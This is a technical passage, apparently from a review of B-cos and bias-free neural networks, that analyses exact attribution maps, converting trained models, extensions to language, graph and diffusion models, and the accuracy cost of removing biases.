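Attention is not homogeneous, however. Suppose two tokens have match scores of 1 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Each score multiplies two tokens together, so doubling every token quadruples the scores to 4 and 0, and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. The output therefore doesn't double, and the ordinary gradient doesn't have the guarantee it has in an X-DNN.

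### Positional embeddings and other added inputs

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs, so a classifier that averages them gives the same result. Vision transformers usually solve this by adding a learned vector to each token for its position. If E is the matrix of these vectors, the first attention layer receives X + E.

The rest of the network multiplies the image tokens and the embeddings E by the same matrices, so part of every logit comes from E and is missing from the pixels' contributions. Böhle and colleagues concede that this makes maps for the pixels alone incomplete, and leave designing vision transformers without such biases to future work. They report that the embeddings don't make the maps harder to interpret, but a convincing map can still omit a large share of the logit. A user can measure the omission by subtracting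 the map's sum from the logit, and a backward pass to the embeddings would divide it among the positions.

The earlier *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) avoids the problem by replacing the positional embeddings with attention priors. Each attention head learns a table with one number for every pair of positions. The layer either adds these numbers to the match scores before the softmax, or applies a separate softmax to them and multiplies the result by the usual attention weights. Both versions convey position by changing the weight each token gets, without adding anything to the tokens, so the contributions still sum to the logit.

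Their motive was different. B-cos units must align with their inputs, so adding positions to the tokens would force the units to match particular content at particular places, which could harm generalisation. The multiplicative version was also the most accurate option they tried.

The same design applies layer normalisation only to the tokens that determine the attention weights, and not to the values. The paper doesn't discuss it, but by the scaling rule this gives the layer degree 1, apart from the effect of ε. Doubling every token doubles the values but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because normalisation cancels the doubling first. The network's other parts are B-cos units, MaxOut, averaging and skip connections, which also have degree 1. The transformer is therefore both dynamic-linear and homogeneous, and its ordinary Gradient × Input scores also sum to the logit. The offset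 β inside the normalisation layer doesn't break homogeneity, because it affects only the attention weights.

Any other quantity that a network adds to its signal causes the same omission as positional embeddings. A graph network for molecules, for example, may add information about the bond between two atoms to the signal that passes between them. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) note in *B-cos GNNs* that their contribution maps score atoms and their features but not these bonds. The atoms' scores therefore leave out whatever the bonds contribute directly.

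Image generators that remove noise step by step take both a text prompt and a noisy picture as input. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) observe that the noisy picture acts like a bias when the prompt is being explained, as does the prompt when the picture is being explained. Random noise added between steps is another constant term, so they use a sampling method that adds none.

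### Six values for each pixel

B-cos vision networks describe a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b by six numbers:

[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

Böhle and colleagues give two reasons for this encoding. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is zero whatever its weights. A network trained to produce large outputs would therefore favour bright regions. With six values, black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the values of every pixel sum to 3. The encoding also gives every colour its own direction. An almost black pixel, (0.001, 0, 0), points in the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0), so a B-cos unit's cosine is the same for both. The three additional values give the two pixels different directions, which is necessary for showing the weights as colour pictures.

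The encoding has a side effect that is an inference from its algebra and not a finding of the B-cos papers. Since r + (1 − r) = 1 at every pixel, the input always contains a constant. Take a model with a single red value that computes 2r + 5. It has a bias of 5 and is not homogeneous. With both r and 1 − r as inputs, the same model can be written without a bias:

2r + 5 = 7r + 5(1 − r)

At r = 0.4, the output is 5.8 in both forms. In the first, the pixel contributes 0.8 and the bias 5. In the second, the two contributions are 2.8 and 3, so the pixel receives the whole 5.8. Without the bias parameter, the attribution map sums exactly to the output, but it now includes the constant 5, which does not depend on the pixel's colour.

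A B-cos unit with B = 2 can do nearly the same. If it reads one pixel with six equal weights, its linear output is always 1.22. The shrinking factor varies with the colour, but only between 0.71 and 1, so the unit's final output stays between 0.87 and 1.22 for every possible pixel. Later layers can use this output as an approximate bias.

No real image is encoded as the all-zero input, because the encoding includes both r and 1 − r, which can't both be zero. Black and white are equally far from it. Halving an encoded image makes each pixel's values sum to 1.5, but in a real image they always sum to 3. A B-cos network can therefore be homogeneous over all possible inputs and still behave, on real images, like a network with a bias. This also affects what a score measured against the zero baseline means for a user, since no image corresponds to that baseline.

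The networks that Arya and colleagues convert use a different version, which subtracts each channel's average over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. If red becomes r′, its partner 1 − r becomes −r′, so the two sum to 0 instead of 1 and equal weights no longer produce a constant. To keep the trained network's behaviour, Arya and colleagues give the first channel half of each original colour weight and the second channel minus half, since (w/2)r′ + (−w/2)(−r′) = wr′. The all-zero input is now a real picture, a flat image in the average colour. But any pixel of exactly that colour contributes nothing, which is another form of the problem with black pixels.

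Bernold and colleagues used the constant sum to check and correct images reconstructed from the prompt's contributions alone. Their image generator produces all six values, so they can check whether each reconstructed pair sums to 1. For a penguin in a green hat, the reconstruction was noticeably darker than the generated image because the contributions left out the biases. After they divided each value by the sum of its pair, the mean squared error was only 0.0045.

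They take this match as evidence that the explanation remains faithful. But dividing by the sum can hide a large missing contribution. If the true pair is (0.8, 0.2) and the prompt contributes (0.4, 0.1), dividing by the sum gives exactly (0.8, 0.2), even though half of the output is missing. The match therefore shows only that the prompt's contributions have the right colour proportions, not that they account for the whole output.

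### Biases learned without bias parameters

The ResNet-18 whose maps highlighted the image border had learned such a constant. Böhle and colleagues call it an implicit bias, as opposed to the explicit biases stored as parameters. The six-value encoding may have made the border especially easy to use. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros so that they can apply filters at its edges. In the usual encoding these zeros match black pixels, but in the six-value encoding no real pixel is all zeros, so a filter can detect the border in every image.

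Böhle and colleagues limit the training loss's reward for negative evidence, which they blamed for this behaviour, in two ways. The first is the logit bias, the fixed constant that they add to every logit. For C classes it is

b = log(1/(C − 1))

With 1,000 classes, b is −6.9. When all the logits are zero, it cuts the total loss of the 999 wrong classes from 692 to 1.0 and raises the loss of the correct class from 0.69 to 6.9.

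The logit bias is an explicit constant, but it does little harm to the explanation. It is known in advance and is the same for every class and image, so it cancels when a user compares two classes.

Networks with normalisation layers could still rely on negative evidence, so the second measure is the training target of 1/C for wrong classes. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit z is

σ(z + b) − t

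where σ is the sigmoid and t is the target. If t = 0, the slope is always positive, so lowering a wrong class's logit always reduces the loss, however low the logit already is. If t = 1/C, the slope is zero at z = 0 and negative below it, so a very negative logit increases the loss.

This change moved the highlights from the border to the objects, but it only alters what training rewards. The border and the constant pairs are still in the input, and a network can still use them if that lowers the loss. Subtracting the average map over all classes cancelled the part of the border's contribution that the classes shared, but it can't remove a constant that differs between classes, such as a fixed score advantage for a class that is common in the training data.

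The benefit of the logit bias is also less certain than its rationale suggests. When Arya and colleagues removed it from a converted ResNet-18, localisation rose from 86.8 to 92.6 percent, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Localisation should have fallen according to the argument about positive evidence, though this was a single run on one network.

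## Converting trained models, and extensions to language, graphs and generation

Böhle and colleagues trained their B-cos networks from random weights, which takes more compute than most users of large models have. Arya and colleagues instead convert a trained ordinary network, a method they call B-cosification. This works because a ReLU network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1.

### Converting an image classifier

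The first half of the conversion rewrites the network without changing any of its outputs:

1. Widen the first layer from three colour channels to six, splitting each trained weight between a colour and its complement.
2. Keep every ReLU. A ReLU is a MaxOut unit whose second weight vector is all zeros, so contribution maps can pass through it.
3. Keep the weights at their trained lengths instead of rescaling them to length 1.
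4. Treat every linear layer as a B-cos layer with B = 1 and a bias.

The other half of the conversion changes the function the network computes. Arya and colleagues delete all the biases, set B to 2 and continue training on the original task. With B = 2, a unit whose weights have a cosine of 0.1 with its input returns a tenth of its former output, so the network needs the further training to recover.

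They also tried gentler ways of changing B on ResNet-18. Raising B gradually over all 90 epochs (passes through the training data) gave 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 71.5 percent for the sudden change. Letting the network learn B gave 71.8 percent and slightly better localisation. Because these differences are small, they kept the sudden change.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Localisation |
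|---|---|---|
| Original network | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B = 1, biases removed | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| B = 2, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| B = 2, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| B = 2, biases shrunk by a strong penalty | 71.6% | 91.2% |

Neither change improves localisation much without the other. (The B = 1 network appears to be bias-free, because the B = 2 network in the same comparison has exactly the same scores as the bias-free one.) The network in the last row has the best localisation, but the penalty only pulls its biases towards zero, so its maps may be slightly incomplete.

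Arya and colleagues converted twelve ImageNet classifiers and recorded when each one matched the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs. Five of them show the range:

| | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epoch of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
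| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| ViT-L with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

ViT-S, a small vision transformer, needed 10 epochs instead of 90, a 9.0x speedup. For DenseNet-121, the paper gives 4.7x in one place and 5.0x in another, which correspond to catching up in epoch 19 and epoch 18. The average speedup of 5.2x covers only the ten networks that caught up. It also doesn't count training the original network, which is fair if its weights are already public.

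Five of the twelve converted networks beat their originals. Part of their gain probably comes from the extra training, since ResNet-18 improved by a point even at B = 1. The strongest original, the ResNet-50 with newer weights, lost the most, falling by 3.6 points. Localisation scores were 33 to 71 points higher than with the originals' W(x)x maps and reached the level of B-cos networks trained from scratch.

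### Explaining a similarity instead of a class

CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors in the same space and places a picture of a cow near the caption "A photo of a cow". It can classify images without training on the task by picking the label whose caption is nearest. Arya and colleagues converted the version with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained the converted model on either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, to reproduce the original's image vectors, which requires no class labels.

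The original model classified 51.5 percent of natural images correctly without task training. The converted versions reached 47.2 percent after training on ImageNet and 44.7 percent after training on CC3M. On specialised images, the original reached 45.2 percent, the ImageNet version 34.3 percent and the CC3M version 39.0 percent.

When a model matches images to captions, the contribution map divides the match score among the pixels. A fixed caption gives a fixed vector, which acts as one more row of weights after the last layer, so the pixel contributions still sum exactly to the score. The map covers only the image, so it doesn't show how individual words affect the caption's vector.

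These maps were diffuse. CLIP's last layer takes a weighted average of vectors from different image positions, and the maps spread over all of them. Arya and colleagues sharpened the maps by weighting each position by its cosine similarity to the caption, raised to a power p. With a large p, only the best-matching positions count, and the map concentrates on the object. But CLIP doesn't classify with this reweighted average, so the sharper map is an exact decomposition of a different score from the one the model uses.

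### Language classifiers

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These language models process a whole text at once, and users fine-tune them for tasks such as sorting news by topic. The researchers removed every bias, including those in attention and layer normalisation, and replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers at B = 1.5.

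It also removes the tanh activation that BERT applies just before classification, which Wang and colleagues found made the explanations numerically unstable. A likely reason is that a detached pass would have to treat tanh(z) as z multiplied by tanh(z)/z, which requires dividing by z even when z is close to zero.

Unlike image classifiers, published language models usually haven't been trained for their final task before conversion, so Wang and colleagues convert the model and train it on the task in the same run, using binary cross-entropy as in the vision networks. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the converted BERT reached its best validation score after about 3,700 steps, half as many as ordinary fine-tuning, but scored 89.9 percent against 94.1. Twenty epochs of additional training on Wikipedia before the task training raised the score to 91.8 percent but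 required about 31,000 more steps.

The method exactly decomposes the logit of one class into contributions from the input tokens' embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the products over all dimensions of its embedding. BERT adds a position vector to each token's word vector, so a score computed on their sum combines the contributions of word and position. A score computed on the word vector alone would leave out the position's contribution, as in vision transformers.

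### Faithfulness tests on text

Wang and colleagues used three tests. For comprehensiveness, they masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over masking 10 to 90 percent of the text. For sufficiency, they kept only those tokens, so a small drop is good. The third test is a text version of the grid test. They joined passages from two classes into one text and measured the share of positive contributions that fell on the correct passage, which would be 50 percent by chance.

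| BERT | AG News (topics) | IMDB (reviews) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary | 95.8% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy, B-cos | 94.8% | 90.9% | 79.4% |
| Comprehensiveness, best method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Comprehensiveness, best other method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Comprehensiveness, B-cos contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Joined passages, best method on ordinary BERT | 84.5% | 71.3% | 67.2% |
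| Joined passages, B-cos contributions | 87.9% | 70.3% | 77.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that the contributions from B-cos BERT scored an average of 14.6 points higher on comprehensiveness than the best method on ordinary BERT. That comparison changes both the model and the explanation, and a model whose predictions collapse more easily under masking will score higher with any explanation. Within B-cos BERT, the contributions scored an average of 8.7 points higher than the best competing method. They also scored best on sufficiency, where the drop in confidence was negative on all three datasets, meaning that the model was more confident when given only the selected tokens than when given the full text. But on joined IMDB passages, a sampling estimate of Shapley values on ordinary BERT scored one point higher than the contributions.

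Two attributions of the same trained network can also score differently on these tests. On the same B-cos BERT, Gradient × Input with the ordinary gradient scored 48 to 54 percent on joined passages, close to chance, while the detached pass scored 70 to 88 percent. One reason is that layer normalisation prevents the ordinary-gradient attributions from adding up to the logit.

An ablation on HateXplain helps to separate the effect of exact sums from that of raising B. The W(x)x map of an ordinary BERT, which leaves out the biases, placed 70.2 percent of positive contributions on the right passage. A converted BERT with B = 1, whose contributions sum exactly to its output, also scored 70.2 percent. Raising B to 1.5 increased the score to 77.6 percent. Exact sums made no difference to localisation, as with the ResNet-50 in the vision experiments, but comprehensiveness rose from 44.9 for the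 ordinary BERT to 57.2 for the converted BERT with B = 1.

In a human study, five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 short texts from 1 to 5. The B-cos explanations averaged 3.37 for how understandable they were and 3.48 for how much the raters agreed with them. The best competitor, DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers of an ordinary BERT, averaged 2.94 and 3.16, and the differences were statistically significant. These ratings measure whether explanations make sense to people, not whether they describe the model correctly.

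### What a larger B does to a language model

A larger B gave better localisation in vision networks, but in BERT, comprehensiveness on HateXplain peaked at about B = 1.5 and then fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to sparse explanations at high B, where nearly all tokens score close to zero and their ranking therefore contains little information beyond the first few.

A high B also changed what the model relied on. About 60 percent of the HateXplain examples have the positive label, and at B = 2.5 the model predicted that label much more often than it should have. More of the attribution also went to the two marker tokens that BERT adds to every text. These markers are identical in every input, so the network can use them in place of a bias, as the B-cos ResNet-18 did with the image border.

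The B-cos models also relied more on spurious cues. Of the test posts that contain the word "black", 49 percent have the positive label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53 percent of them, while the B-cos version predicted it for 57 percent at B = 1.5 and 74 percent at B = 2.5. A model converted for an audit can therefore be more biased than the original.

Scores for single tokens can be inconsistent. In phrases such as "not good", the two scores usually summed to the right sign, but the score for "good" was positive in some texts and negative in others with the same sentiment. A phrase's total score does not determine the score of each word. Wang and colleagues consider the method suitable for tasks in which particular words are the evidence, and less suitable for multi-step reasoning or checking facts.

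### Text generation

Wang and colleagues describe their work on generative models as a first exploration. They converted GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which predict the next token, using B = 1.1. This setting is very mild, since a unit with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 79 percent of its linear output, compared with 10 percent at B = 2. They left the final layer, which turns vectors into scores for the vocabulary, as an ordinary linear layer. This doesn't affect the sum of the attributions as long as the layer has no bias.

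The explanations were tested on sentences in which a known earlier word determines what should come next. The score is the average of 1 divided by that earlier word's rank, so a score of 1 means it always ranked first.

| | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, names | Llama 3.2, grammar | Llama 3.2, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
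| Occlusion | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| B-cos contributions | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

On GPT-2, two existing methods designed for transformers did almost as well, with up to 0.74 on grammar and a perfect score on names. The improvement is clearer on Llama, although those two methods have no Llama scores to compare with.

Each map divides the logit of one next token among all the tokens before it. In a long answer, the model itself generated most of those tokens. A map for the last word of a paragraph can therefore attribute much of the logit to the previous sentence and little to the prompt, even though the prompt led to that sentence. Golden's method already gives exact sums for unmodified language models, so the reason to convert one is to align its weights.

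### Graphs

A graph network works on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer adds up the vectors of every node's neighbours and passes each total through a small network. Groß and colleagues replaced these small networks with stacks of B-cos units.

They prove that the logits then divide exactly among the node features. If each neighbour j sends Wⱼxⱼ, the sum W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … equals a single wide matrix [W₁ W₂ …] times the concatenated features. Stacking layers multiplies their matrices, as in any dynamic-linear network. Finally, the network computes a score for every node and adds up the scores.

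Groß and colleagues restrict their analysis to sums and leave averages, maxima and attention to future work. This restriction is stricter than exactness requires. Their proof allows each message to have a fixed weight, so it also covers an average over three neighbours, which is a sum with weights of 1/3. A maximum also preserves exactness, because it selects one neighbour's value in each dimension, as max pooling does in images. Only training such networks would show whether the weights still align with meaningful patterns.

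The edges get no share of the logit. They determine which matrices the network multiplies, so they affect the output through W(x), as attention weights do in a transformer. This matters in one of the test datasets, for which Groß and colleagues attached a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to random molecules. The network had to identify both the halogen and its position on the ring. The position depends only on how the atoms are connected, so the map has to attribute the effect of the bonds to the atoms. The network also takes bond types as input, and the map leaves out their direct contributions.

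Groß and colleagues compared the highest-scoring nodes with the nodes known to determine the label using the Jaccard score, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. If five nodes determine the label and the five highest-scoring nodes include four of them, the Jaccard score is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Jaccard score | House or ring of five nodes | Halogens on benzene | Handwritten digits |
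|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| IG | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos contributions | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

GNNExplainer searches for a mask over the edges that preserves the prediction, and GSAT trains a network that selects edges as it classifies. Explaining a graph took about 1 millisecond with B-cos, 61 to 78 milliseconds with integrated gradients, and around 300 milliseconds with GNNExplainer.

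Groß and colleagues point out that agreement with a known answer measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The digits are a particularly weak test. Each node is an image patch, and the correct answer is defined as all patches that aren't black, so ranking the patches by brightness would score a perfect 1.

IG also ran on an ordinary graph network, so the comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the model. Running IG on the B-cos model would have separated the two. On the datasets without bond types, this would have taken only one ordinary backward pass, because a network made only of B-cos units and sums is homogeneous.

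The change in predictive performance depended on the data. On two sets of real molecules, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On the digits, the ordinary network's F1 was 0.86 in one of the paper's tables and about 0.90 in another, and it rose to 0.93 after the change in design. These redesigned networks use neither ReLU nor MaxOut, so they are effectively linear at B = 1. Raising B to 2 improved F1 on one of the molecule sets from 0.58 to 0.70, but B supplies both the nonlinearity and the alignment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

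### Concepts and generated pictures

*FaCT* (2025) splits a B-cos network's logit among learned concepts, because pixel attributions don't show which intermediate patterns the network has combined. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into the network, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction stands for a concept, such as a wheel.

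Suppose two concepts are active, with strengths 2 and 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The reconstructed activation is (2.5, 1). If the later layers multiply it by the row (3, −1), the logit is 6.5. The first concept contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes 1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.5. Sparse autoencoders usually have biases, which would add a term that belongs to no concept, so *FaCT* uses a version without them. Each concept's strength is then also a weighted sum of pixels, and a backward pass can trace it to the image.

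The sum is exact for the network that computes with the reconstruction. If the original activation was (2.6, 0.9), the same row would have given 6.9, and the 0.4 difference from the sum is not attributed to any concept. Calling a direction "wheel" is also an interpretation that needs evidence beyond this arithmetic.

In the B-cos image generator of Bernold and colleagues, W(x) has a row for every value in the output picture. Multiplying a row by the prompt's embeddings gives each word's contribution to that value, and the rest comes from the noisy picture being denoised. Because sampling adds no fresh noise, multiplying the matrices of successive steps would in principle split the finished picture into contributions from the prompt and from the initial noise.

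### Exact maps with a grid in them

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, Kleinmann and colleagues (2025) found regular grid patterns in the contribution maps of B-cos networks for chest X-rays. The maps still summed to the logits. The patterns came from strided layers, which shrink the image by applying their filters only at every second position.

The effect appears even in a single row of pixels when a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) is centred on every second pixel. The filter covers each pixel at a centre once and each pixel between centres twice, so if the later layers simply add its outputs, the weights on the pixels are 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on. The map for an even grey image therefore has stripes. They are correct, because the network does count every second pixel twice, but a radiologist could mistake them for structure in the lung or miss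 a faint finding among them.

Blurring before discarding positions removes the stripes. The network applies the filter at every pixel, averages neighbouring results with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and only then keeps every second value. Filter and blur together act like one wider filter, (1/4, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 1/4). A pixel at a centre now gets 1/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.5, and a pixel between two centres gets 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Each output on the grey image is unchanged.

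Kleinmann and colleagues tested BlurPool, which is a blur of this kind, and FLCPooling, which removes the high frequencies (fine detail) that the smaller image can't represent. Both are fixed linear operations without a constant, so the contributions still sum to the logit. Because they change the network's computation, the network has to be trained with them in place. Blurring the finished map instead would also hide the grid and could preserve the total, but the values at each pixel would no longer be the products that the network added up.

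## What the designs cost in accuracy, computation and expressive power

Both designs get exact attributions by restricting what the network can compute. In an X-DNN, multiplying the input by a positive factor α multiplies every class's logit by α, so the predicted class can depend on the input's direction but not on its magnitude.

### What a network without biases can't compute

The restriction is most severe with a single input. Suppose that a network reads a patient's temperature and has to flag values above 38 °C. A reading of 39 is a reading of 37 multiplied by 1.054, so a network without biases must put both patients in the same class. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a bias-free ReLU network with one input can only compute

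f(x) = w₊ReLU(x) + w₋ReLU(−x)

whatever its depth and width. This is one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, meeting at zero. The reason is that each unit in the first layer is on for all positive inputs or for all negative ones, and its output there is a multiple of x. The units in the next layer then receive multiples of x too, so they can't switch partway along either half of the line.

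With more inputs, the same limit applies along every ray from the origin, because each linear piece is a cone with its tip there. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that any closed surface around the origin therefore crosses every linear piece of the network. This means the network's outputs on one sphere around the origin determine its outputs everywhere, so no bias-free network can separate the points inside the sphere from those outside it. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) shows the same failure in two-layer and deeper networks on a dataset called the circle.

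They also prove a stronger limit for networks with only one hidden layer. The proof splits ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

Summing the first part over all hidden units gives a linear function L(x), and summing the second gives an even function E(x), which has the same value at x and −x. Every two-layer bias-free ReLU network therefore computes L(x) + E(x). If the network is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), then E(x) must be zero, so the only odd functions these networks can compute are linear.

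This limits what the network can classify. Suppose x belongs to the positive class and its mirror image −x to the negative class. The network must then satisfy L(x) + E(x) > 0 and −L(x) + E(x) < 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 2L(x) > 0, so the linear part alone would classify both points correctly. If every input's mirror image has the opposite label, the network can therefore classify every input correctly only if a linear classifier can. For example, both fail on six equal sectors around the origin with alternating labels.

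One more layer removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

The function is odd. For example, it returns 2 at (3, 1) and −2 at (−3, −1). It is not linear, because it returns 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), and a linear function with those values would return 3 at (3, 1). It still obeys the scaling rule, and adding layers does not remove that constraint.

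Training can impose a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained from small weights on data where every input is as common as its negative and the target function is odd. Under a further assumption about the starting weights, the ReLU network learns the same linear function as a network without ReLUs, at half the speed. In simulations, its weights matched the linear network's rescaled weights to within 1 percent. The journal version, *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2025), concludes that some properties theorists had established for bias-free ReLU networks come from this equivalence.

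In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) constructed a two-class problem on which every network with one hidden layer and no learned biases in that layer misclassifies at least a quarter of the inputs, no matter how many hidden units it has. An ordinary network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function, so this guarantee depends on the biases.

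### Where the restriction helps

In photographs, the scale of the input corresponds roughly to contrast, which most classifiers should ignore. Hesse and colleagues tested whether AlexNet and its bias-free version do so by multiplying the ImageNet validation images by smaller and smaller factors. They trained neither network on low-contrast images. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free network's accuracy did not change.

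An identity from *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* explains the drop. Multiplying a ReLU network's input by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing all its biases by c and multiplying its output by c. At 30 percent contrast, the ordinary AlexNet therefore predicts the class it would predict at full contrast if its biases were 3.3 times as large, and it wasn't trained with biases that large. The bias-free version has no biases, so lowering the contrast doesn't change the class it predicts.

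Lowering the contrast of a photograph of a reflex camera to 30 percent changed the pattern of the ordinary AlexNet's attribution map. The bias-free network's map kept its pattern, as expected, because its X-Gradient scores all scale by the same factor.

Hesse and colleagues write that a softmax classifier's output is then invariant to contrast, but this is true only of the chosen class, not of its probability. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0 at full contrast, the softmax gives the first a probability of 88 percent. At 30 percent contrast the logits are 0.6 and 0, and the probability falls to 65 percent. A system that rejects predictions below some confidence could therefore accept the picture at full contrast and reject it at 30 percent. At zero contrast all the logits are zero, so every class gets the same probability.

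### How a constant input removes the restriction

The constant input of 1 that Srinivas and Fleuret used in their proof also removes the restriction. If the data contain such a feature, a network without biases can compute everything an ordinary one can, because the weight on the constant acts as the bias. Later layers can have biases too, because a ReLU whose only input is the constant, with a weight of 1, passes the 1 to the next layer.

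In the temperature example, the network can now compute x − 38 × 1, which is positive only when x is above 38. The function still satisfies the scaling rule, because doubling both features doubles the output. But in real data the second feature stays at 1, so doubling the temperature alone can change the decision.

The bias then reappears in the attribution. At 39 °C, Gradient × Input gives the temperature a score of 39 and the constant a score of −38. These sum to the output of 1, but the constant is the same for every patient. The guarantee against contrast changes also fails unless the constant scales with the image. The six values per pixel in B-cos networks contain a constant of this kind.

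Many tables of data also contain a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later, and removing its biases had almost no effect. The attributes were one-hot encoded, so each category had its own feature, equal to 1 if the category applied and 0 otherwise. If an attribute's categories cover every case, their features always sum to 1, and the network could have used this constant to rebuild its biases. The result may therefore not carry over to data without such a constant.

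The size of the constant matters for training. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that a feature equal to 1 adds 1 to the dot product of every pair of inputs, which makes inputs from different classes more alike. For example, a dot product of −0.5 would become 0.5. The effect is small when the inputs have norms much larger than 1.

### Accuracy after removing the biases

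Hesse and colleagues described the accuracy loss in their three bias-free ImageNet classifiers as marginal. They reported top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Top-5 accuracy | With biases | Without biases | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation | 92.56% | 91.12% | 1.44 |

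Whether a loss is marginal depends partly on the measure. The ResNet-50 lost 1.44 points of top-5 accuracy, but its error rose from 7.44 to 8.88 percent, so it made 19 percent more errors. Top-5 accuracy also ignores confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, as long as the right one stays in the top five. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) reports top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, for the same design. It fell from 75.81 to 73.51 percent, a loss of 2.30 points. The same benchmark lists 76.12 percent for a standard ResNet-50 and 78.32 percent for a ResNet-152, so tripling the number of layers raised accuracy by 2.20 points, slightly less than removing the biases lowered it.

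Larger losses appear in *B-cos Alignment*, although the paper doesn't list them directly. Böhle and colleagues report each B-cos network's top-1 accuracy, its difference from the standard network, and its difference from a standard network trained without biases. Subtracting the differences gives the accuracy of the two baselines. For ResNet-101, the B-cos version reached 76.3 percent, with differences of −1.1 and +6.2:

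- Standard network: 76.3 + 1.1 = 77.4 percent
- Standard network without biases: 76.3 − 6.2 = 70.1 percent

Removing the biases therefore lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. For DenseNet-161, the same calculation gives 77.1 percent (76.6 + 0.5) with biases and 71.4 percent (76.6 − 5.2) without them, a loss of 5.7 points. The table lists the results for all eleven networks.

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Standard | Standard without biases | Loss from removing biases | B-cos |
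|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 1.1 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 2.6 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 7.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 4.9 | 76.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 1.0 | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 5.7 | 76.6 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 75.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 1.6 | 75.6 |
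| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 75.6 |

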